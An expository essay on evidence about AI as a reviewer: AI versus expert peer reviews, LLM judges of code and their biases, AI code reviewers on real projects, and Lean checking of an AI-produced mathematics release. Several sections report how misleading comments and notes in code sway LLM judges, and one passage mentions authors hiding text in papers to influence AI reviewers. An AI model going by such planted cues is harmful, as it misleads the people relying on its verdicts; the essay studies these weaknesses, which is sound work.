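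No human reviewers took the SPECS test, so it can't show whether the system finds more errors than people do. The test also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer can improve its chance of finding the planted fault by listing more possible faults. One OpenAI model wrote the weaknesses that another had to find, which might make them easier to spot than the mistakes scientists make.

A study of clinical trials by Brian and colleagues (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. They inserted errors into trials and checked whether AI or human reviewers found more of them. Li (2026), a computational biologist and critic of AI reviewing, describes the study in *Is AI review better than human review?* and agrees that AI is good at spotting errors. But Li adds that the task has little in common with an ordinary life sciences review, where no errors have been planted and the reviewer has to decide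 whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

The evidence supports using AI to look for errors, as long as someone checks what it finds. A false alarm takes up some of an author's or editor's time, but an unnoticed error may end up in print. An AI review that finds no problems is only weak evidence that a paper is sound, since even the staged system missed more than a third of the planted weaknesses. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may miss fewer.

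### Paid experts against Claude

AAAI's human reviewers were overworked volunteers, so the AI reviews may have been compared with weak human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, looked for the best human reviews they could get. They used rapidPeer, a service that their own institute at Harvard runs to help academics improve drafts before submitting them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are paid well and don't know who wrote the paper. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. In a survey of 74 authors, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

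The data cover all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In the matched version, it received the same guidelines as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the tuned version, it received a prompt written for reviewing and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews in pairs, without being told which was which. A win counted only if GPT-5.5 picked the same review in both orders. On that rule the tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the human review won none. In the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the verdict changed with the order. (EconoTimes also notes that a figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, which the paper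 doesn't explain.)

GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews on seven aspects of a paper. The results appear in a Chinese news account, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). The AI reviews won 100% of comparisons on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. They averaged 8.7 out of 10, against 6.0 for the human reviews.

The gaps between AI and human scores were largest on the most tedious parts of reviewing. On sources, the AI reviews scored 9.55 and the human reviews 4.73. Web search accounts for much of that gap, since without it Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. On figures and tables, the AI reviews scored 7.57 and the human reviews 2.95, and many of the human reviewers hadn't mentioned the figures.

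Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%), and one of them never chose a human review. Sina also reports how often the editors agreed with each other, so they must have judged at least some of the same pairs, and the 30 judgments may cover as few as ten papers.

The editors agreed with each other 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time, which Sina presents as a striking result. But GPT-5.5 picked the AI review practically every time, so its agreement with the editors is simply the share of the time that they picked the AI review too. Chance agreement is therefore also 87%, and Cohen's kappa is zero:

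kappa = (0.87 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0

The editors' votes support the conclusion that the AI reviews were better, but they can't show that GPT-5.5 can identify when a human review is better.

### Could the judge just like AI prose?

An AI judge may prefer AI-written text even if a different company made the AI that wrote it. King and Worthington tried to rule this out in several ways, which Sina describes.

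The most direct test of whether GPT-5.5 favored AI prose was to have Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. Such a preference should have raised the reviews' scores, but their average fell from 5.93 to 5.87, and the rewritten reviews still didn't win a single comparison.

Length didn't explain the result either, because the AI review won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were about equally long. The matched version scored 8.2 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that Claude didn't gain much of an unfair advantage from any later, published versions of the older papers in its training data.

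King and Worthington also alternated Claude and GPT models as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. The AI reviews won more than 90% of the time with either judge.

These checks make it unlikely that a simple preference for AI prose explains the result. They are less effective at ruling out a shared idea of what a good review contains. Two models might both rate a long, orderly list of every possible improvement above a single paragraph explaining why the central argument fails, while an expert might prefer the paragraph. Rewriting that paragraph would not increase the number of points it makes, and a second AI judge might make the same mistake as the first.

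AI judges do share preferences of this kind in a related task, comparing AI-written surveys of scientific literature. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and AI judges make these comparisons. Two AI judges from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, even those on which they matched the experts poorly. The study suggests that both were swayed by fluency and formatting, and gave too little weight to whether the cited papers supported the claims.

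### Checking the reviews against the papers

King and Worthington's best answer to this objection is a test that doesn't depend on taste. They split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into claims about the paper, hid the source of each claim, and had a model check each one against the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, as it would be if a reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks when they were in its fifth section.

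The model marked the claim as wrong in 152 of 956 checks of human reviewers' claims (15.9%) and in 57 of 1,039 checks of Claude's (5.5%). It marked at least one claim as wrong in 64% of the human reviews and 37% of the AI reviews.

The checking model seems to have been reliable. People repeated 90 of its checks and agreed with 87. In each of the other three, the model had wrongly marked one of Claude's claims as false. The researchers also included 258 statements they had altered to be false, and the model caught all of them and passed 258 true ones. A separate check of the tuned reviews found that all 651 cited works with a standard identifier exist.

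So the AI reviewer read the papers more accurately than the paid experts did, but that doesn't show its criticisms were better. A manuscript will rarely contradict a criticism like "The sample is too small to support this conclusion", so that criticism would rarely count as an error, even if it were foolish.

Respondents to the AAAI survey, by contrast, thought the AI reviews slightly more likely than human ones to contain technical errors. The two results can both be right, because the studies differed in model, subject and method. AAAI used an older model on papers full of equations and asked people for their impressions, while King and Worthington used a newer model on social science and counted contradictions.

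### Objections from working scientists

Li argues that the former editors couldn't judge the scientific depth of the reviews because they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. EconoTimes confirms that they hadn't read the manuscripts. The objection applies less to the AI judge. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it had the full manuscript. But this result again relies on the AI judge to settle the point in dispute.

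Erz (2026) collects further criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. King and Worthington describe their papers as ranging from statistics to purely qualitative work, but critics who went through the appendix found that nearly all were quantitative. The editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. A language model also wrote the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody tested them against human-written criteria. Erz still credits the study with a wide range of robustness checks and accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

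A paper's authors are probably the best placed to compare two reviews of it, but their opinions differ from study to study. At AAAI, authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concedes that authors have their own bias, since they may prefer whichever review asks them to do less.

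Li objects more broadly that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal review cycle, in which authors must answer every comment. A list of thirty suggestions is harmless if the author can ignore most of it, but could take weeks to answer if the journal requires a reply to each one. Authors who submitted to AAAI could respond to the AI review but didn't have to answer each point.

Two experiments in real review cycles tested AI help for human reviewers, so Li's point about fully AI-written reviews stands. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 reviews at the 2025 ICLR conference, in which 27% of the human reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference.

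The ICML experiment also shows why a clean comparison will be hard to run. According to Sina, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers assigned to work without AI admitted using it anyway.

### Helping authors revise

Two comparisons at medical journals, both summarised by King and Worthington, seem to contradict each other. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

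Neither study's result refutes the other's, because the studies measured different things and used different models and human reviewers. One compared the points that the reviews raised, and the other had editors rate the reviews' quality. A clear, well-organised and polite review could earn a high rating from an editor while covering fewer points than a specialist's rough notes.

Early data from the *BMJ* resemble the cardiology result. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an experienced editor rate 25 AI reviews and ten human reviews of five submissions. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews averaged 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews averaged 2.7. For constructiveness, the AI reviews averaged 4.0 and the human reviews 3.0. A study of five papers with one editor is too small to be conclusive,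 but the models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are likely to do better.

AI reviews also raise many of the same points as human ones. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, cites earlier work in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers covered a significant fraction of the issues that human reviewers had raised and added others.

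AI reviews do not consistently match the best human review. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, which presents an AI reviewing tool, reports that GPT-5.2's full review was at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers. That is far below King and Worthington's near-perfect score, even though top-rated reviewers of published papers are presumably no better prepared than rapidPeer's. Different models, fields and ways of judging may all contribute to the gap.

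Authors already have good reason to ask an AI to review their drafts. The review is cheap and arrives within hours, and the author can ignore the parts that are wrong. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, recommends getting an AI review before submitting to a journal and drafting a reply as if a human reviewer had raised the same points.

Nobody has shown that papers improve more after an AI review than after a human one. King and Worthington say they didn't measure how the authors' revisions turned out. A study could test this by giving some authors an AI review and others a human one, then having specialists compare the revised papers.

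AI reviewers could also steer every author in the same direction. Baumann and colleagues compared all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They scored how similar two reviews were in language and content, with 1 meaning identical. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if both were AI-generated and 0.467 if neither was. The difference is small, and some of the supposedly human reviews may have had AI help.

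The effect was larger in a simulation with 60 of the papers, where AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The models also reused phrases across papers. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

Because AI reviews tend to be alike, an author who asks for a second one is less likely to learn about something the first missed. Similarity isn't a fault in itself, since two reviewers who both notice that a proof is wrong should write similar things. Li also cites the finding against King and Worthington's use of one model to judge another, but it's indirect evidence on that point because Baumann and colleagues measured how alike AI reviews are, not how well AI judges rate them.

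### Deciding what to publish

Reviewers can give an author good advice without ranking the paper against others, but journals and conferences have limited space and must choose between papers. The AI reviewers in the simulation were poor at ranking papers. Baumann and colleagues found that their scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, compared with 0.49 with each other. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, with averages of 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

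Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance at the real conference, using the 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-generated review. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

This comparison probably makes human reviewers look slightly better than they are. Papers had about four reviews each, mostly by humans, so the human average usually rested on more scores and was less affected by any one unusual score. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. An experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which Baumann and colleagues cite, found that acceptance depended heavily on which reviewers a paper happened to get.

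AI reviewers' generosity is a more obvious problem when they have to accept or reject a paper. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions.

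The 25% acceptance rate applies to the whole conference, so the right rate for these 137 papers may have been different. The models also had no target acceptance rate. A lenient reviewer is still useful if it gives better papers higher scores, because the organisers can raise the score required for acceptance. A reviewer that passes every paper doesn't help them decide which to accept.

Adjusting a model's scores to fit past human scores, called calibration, seems to help. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was calibrated on reviews from ICLR 2025. Its scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. That is a low standard, because human reviewers often disagree. A system calibrated to match human scores may also learn the reviewers' biases, including any preference for famous universities.

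AI reviewers can also reward polished writing. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Some authors have also hidden text in their papers to try to influence AI reviewers, a practice most conferences forbid.

The AAAI pilot can't show whether AI reviews lead to better decisions. The AI reviews contained no recommendations, and every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. Only 14% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and nobody knows whether those changes were improvements.

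The evidence for letting AI decide what to publish is therefore weak, and King and Worthington don't claim that their results support it. Turner describes one of their proposals: authors would run a journal's official AI review themselves and submit it with a letter explaining where they disagree. The editor could compare that review with a second AI review from a prompt the journal keeps private, and call in human reviewers for the hard cases. Turner thinks an accountable person should make the final decision, because it is a judgment about what a field ought to read.

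## Reviewing code when the program can also be run

Running a program often settles whether it works, whereas people can argue for years about whether a paper deserved publication. If a judge approves a sorting function that returns an unsorted list, the judge was wrong, however good its reasons sounded. Code is therefore one of the few kinds of work for which researchers can easily get ground truth in bulk.

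A software test gives a program an input and compares the output with the right answer. Failing a fair test proves that a program is faulty, but passing proves much less, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start from zero and keep any larger number it finds. It would handle 3, 8 and 5 correctly, but for −3, −8 and −5 it would return 0 instead of −3. Passing tests is also little evidence that other people can read and maintain the code, or that the project needs it.

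### The same code with a different note

Zhao and colleagues used 5,352 pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is right and the other wrong. The tasks were writing a program, repairing one, and writing a test. The judge had to pick the better answer, and the researchers tried twelve changes to the prompt without changing the code. One swapped the order of the two answers. The other eleven added short notes that described the answers differently, such as calling the first "a refined revision" and the second "the original, unrefined draft".

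The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, when it judged answers to program-writing tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often the model picked the first answer.

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer was right | Accuracy when the second was right | Picks of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 58% |
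| Has a confident tone | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| Is a refined revision | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 24% | 77% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 66% | 39% | 64% |
| Is long and detailed | 30% | 72% | 29% |

Most of these notes raised accuracy when they pointed to the right answer and lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one. The note about length had the opposite effect, because it made the judge less likely to choose the answer the note described. Accuracy averaged over both positions stays between 50% and 53% in every row. The judge could hardly tell good code from bad to begin with, and the notes only changed which answer it guessed. But on a benchmark that always listed the right answer first, the confident tone would appear to raise accuracy from 61% to 93%.

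The confident tone also made the judge look more reliable by making its verdicts more consistent. The judge gave the same verdict on a second run 59% of the time without a note and 86% of the time with the note.

Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, was a better judge, and its accuracy changed less. The "refined revision" note raised its accuracy on program-writing from 68% to 77% when the first answer was right, and lowered it from 75% to 65% when the second was right. But these figures leave out the 56% of cases in which it gave no readable verdict.

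The paper's introduction reports that the accuracy of a larger and more capable judge, a GPT model, fell from 77.46% to 62.51% on test-writing. It attributes the fall to distraction, a note about "rich formatting and engaging trivia", but the results table gives 62.51% for the note about a well-known model and 60.96% for distraction. In both cases the note described the right answer, so it must have made the judge less likely to choose that answer.

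A more serious problem is that every GPT figure on test-writing is exactly 19.03 points above the figure for Qwen3-4B under the same prompt: 77.46 against 58.43 with no note, 62.51 against 43.48 with the model's name, and 60.96 against 41.93 with the distraction. The gap is always 12.48 points on program-writing and 8.50 on repair. Separate tests of two models would not produce the same gap to two decimal places under all twelve prompts. Unless the researchers can explain the constant gaps, the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence about GPT.

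### Comments that change nothing

Better evidence about larger models comes from Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They put the cue inside the code, in places that don't affect what the program does. Programmers can write comments, which the computer ignores, and can name variables however they like. The researchers took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and made six such changes. Six models then judged each solution on its own. These are GPT-4o's results for Java:

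| Change to the code | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% |
| Comment: "Correct code" | 91.8% | 51.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 87.0% | 59.0% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 80.1% | 67.3% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 59.8% | 78.5% |
| Random variable names | 84.8% | 55.8% |
| An added function that the program never uses | 81.5% | 58.8% |

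The comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect, reducing the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted by 26.7 percentage points. The question was whether the program did its job, though a human reviewer would also object to a false comment. The words "Correct code" made GPT-4o more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs, and had a larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Python, the share of correct programs that Claude accepted rose from 64% to 83%, and the share of incorrect programs it rejected fell from 81% to 65%. Putting an expert's name on the code had a much smaller effect than either of these changes.

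Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the bias. All six models are now old, but some code reviewers from 2026 also trusted misleading comments in a study discussed below.

### Fourteen judges that approved almost everything

A judge can be too lenient without any cue in the prompt. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Running a program can show that it's broken, but not whether feedback about it is valid, so human experts labelled which feedback was valid for six of the models. Labelling five of those six took about 200 hours.

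Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which included wrong suggestions and remarks about code that the student hadn't written. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% would be right this often:

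(0.925 × 0.96) + (0.075 × 0.25) ≈ 0.91

An accuracy of 91% sounds good, but a judge that approved everything without reading it would score 92.5%.

This leniency also makes the models that write the feedback look more alike than they are. Experts found 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. The same judge would pass about 95% of Claude's and 93% of GPT-4's, shrinking the gap from 9 points to less than 2. A developer relying on the judge might reasonably conclude that the two models were equally good.

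Adding more judges helps little if they all make the same mistake. A majority vote of the 14 caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues got more accurate scores by using the human labels to estimate each judge's two error rates and correct for them. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback fell to 1.2 percentage points, from 2.8 with the four-judge rule. The correction gives a better estimate of a model's overall quality, but doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong.

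### When the tests themselves are wrong

Current models are far less lenient, at least with short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any fault.

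Farrag had to do a lot of work to establish which programs were correct before arriving at those figures. He was repeating an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had found that asking for explanations and fixes made models reject many more correct programs. In part of the original data, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so a program could pass without being checked. Under the original scoring, the new reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when given the longer prompt, but many of those programs weren't correct. Even after an audit with stronger tests, Farrag found inputs that broke another 79 programs labelled as correct.

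Farrag looked for these inputs only where a reviewer had rejected the program. Each correction was justified, but a faulty program that every reviewer approved would have kept its "correct" label, so the true rate of missed bugs may be higher than 1%.

When most code is correct, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of rejections wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy. At Farrag's rates for the longer prompt, a reviewer would reject nearly all 10 buggy programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of the rejections would be false alarms.

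Changes to large, real programs are much harder to judge. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a popular framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. By a stricter set of tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole project, run it and write their own tests. (Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses AI reviewers in this way.)

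The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were less common. Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. Shen and colleagues report that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter tests. If the reviewers screened all the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, at their average error rates, about 11% of the patches they accepted would still be wrong.

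But the stricter tests may reject correct patches, because they derive partly from the official fix and can fail a patch for not copying one of its details. During the recheck, the researchers relabelled seven "wrong" patches as correct because a test required a detail nobody had requested, such as a particular function name or error message. According to a Claude model's classification, 32 of the 55 patches still labelled wrong failed a test of behaviour that the original bug report may not require, so a reviewer may have been right to accept them. With those 32 excluded, the study no longer had clear evidence that reviewers caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort.

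So tests can be loose enough to pass broken programs or strict enough to fail sound ones. Test results can still help a reviewer. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches once they had the official test results, and two then judged every patch correctly. In another study that Farrag cites, simply telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference. Judges that can run code may still reach a wrong verdict, since they sometimes abandon their own findings when a note says that an expert disagrees.

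### Finding bugs in real projects

The history of real projects is another source of ground truth, because it records bugs that people later found and fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced such bugs back to the pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer asks a project to accept) that introduced them. They then had AI reviewers examine those changes as they stood at the time, without telling the reviewers that there was a bug to find.

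On 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, the best AI reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, mentioned the known bug among its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 pull requests from one company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, whereas some of the open-source fixes may have been.

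The reviewers mostly read and searched the code, and Claude Opus 5 ran any of it in only 9.7% of its steps. Being able to run a program gives little protection if the reviewer seldom does it. Some reviewers also believed a misleading comment or pull request description, as the older judges did in Moon and colleagues' experiment.

Results vary widely with the choice of bugs and reviewers. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *CR-Bench-v2* that even the strongest systems they tested found only about a third of known bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The detection rates in this study and the Microsoft study ignore false alarms, as they do in the AAAI test with planted weaknesses, although the Microsoft study's limit of five comments leaves less room for guessing.

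### What developers do with the comments

Developers' reactions give some idea of how many AI comments are useful, but the rates in three large studies range from 17% to 73% because the studies measure different things. The highest rate comes from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

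On GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, marking a comment as resolved only closes the discussion. A developer might do that after fixing a bug or after deciding that the comment is nonsense. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between closing a discussion, applying a suggested edit and repairing the fault. The measure can also miss useful comments, because a discussion can stay open after the developer accepts the advice. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that remained open and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In another 112 the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the AI's suggestion was wrong.

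*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, checking whether suggested changes ended up in the finished code. In 300 projects, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The gap doesn't directly measure quality, because a developer may feel obliged to act on a colleague's comment but can ignore a program without offending anyone. Still, the adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

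Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the 31,073 comments they replied to, rejected 56.3%, and discussed the rest. Common reasons for rejection were false positives and advice that conflicted with the project's practices. But only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in those projects received a reply. Developers who agree with a comment can make the change without replying, so the replies probably overrepresent disagreement. The data also end in September 2025, before much of the improvement that Yang and colleagues measured.

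Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects accepted 45% of the pull requests that only an AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. They blame noisy AI comments, but people may simply choose to review the changes they already want, and a change that no person looks at is unlikely to be accepted whatever the AI writes about it.

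Only an experiment can separate the effect of the AI's comments from the choices of the people who use them. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time.

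## Checking mathematical proofs by program and by language model

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas software tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. If the author writes the proof in a precise enough language, a program can check every step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Around 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, the proof checker mathematicians use most. OpenAI withdrew three papers a day later.

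### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Here is a short one in Lean, which proves that if there is rain and wind, then there is wind and rain.

```
theorem swap (rain wind : Prop) (h : rain ∧ wind) : wind ∧ rain :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions and an assumption, named *h*, that both are true (∧ means "and"). The conclusion, "wind and rain", comes just before the symbol :=.

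The second line is the proof, which applies three rules. The term h.right takes the second half of the assumption, which gives wind, and h.left takes the first half, which gives rain. The rule And.intro then joins these two proofs, in that order, into a proof of both.

A small program called the kernel checks that each rule receives what it requires. To prove "wind and rain", And.intro requires a proof of wind and then a proof of rain, which it receives here. If the author had written h.left first, Lean would find a proof of rain where it needed a proof of wind, and would reject the proof. The theorem may still be true after a rejection, because a rejection means only that this proof fails.

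Longer proofs work the same way, but can also cite theorems that Lean has already checked. Lean's main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 of them, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The check doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so a language model can guess wildly and the kernel will reject its invalid proofs.

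For the same reason the author's name can't affect the result. Suppose someone adds this line above the theorem:

```
-- Proved by a winner of the Fields Medal
```

Lean discards everything after the two dashes as a comment, so the kernel receives the same statement and the same three steps. A language model does receive such comments and has to learn to ignore them, which GPT-4o failed to do with "Correct code".

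### Why the withdrawals say little about Lean

The three withdrawn papers shared one sign error. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, so Lean did not approve these faulty proofs (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

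The three papers that failed are hardly evidence for Lean either. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not fall in one of those. The three also failed together, so they count as one event.

The better reason to trust a checked proof is that the checker accepts only steps that follow from valid rules. Suppose a proof replaces x − (y − 1) with x − y − 1. A tired reader may miss the wrong sign, but Lean would reject the step because no chain of valid rules leads from the first expression to the second.

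### Does the formal statement match the paper?

Lean checks the statement that someone typed in, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

*for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ*

This statement is false, though it looks right. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, because that doesn't require a proof.

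A false statement does little harm because the kernel will not accept a proof of it. A true statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a mistake in the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. It had promised formal versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow, and it apparently posted some of them unfinished. Still, a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the Lech paper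 could easily believe that Lean had checked the conjecture.

These gaps also affect the figure from Leech and colleagues, who wrote four days after the release that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. They added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still had not been checked for this, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

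A Lean expert can usually compare a statement with a paper quickly, but not when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions give the statement its meaning, and an AI generated the library that contains them. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

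According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the proof goes through. This reasoning makes sense for a mistake in the definition of a group on the list, which would probably leave the list incomplete and make the theorem false and unprovable. It offers weaker protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

The assumptions behind a proof also need checking. Lean's keyword *sorry* fills a gap in an unfinished proof, and an author can also declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declares the conclusion as an axiom can prove it in one line. This is easy to catch because Lean will, when asked, list every axiom a theorem depends on.

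Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and asked the Xena post's author to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

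### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

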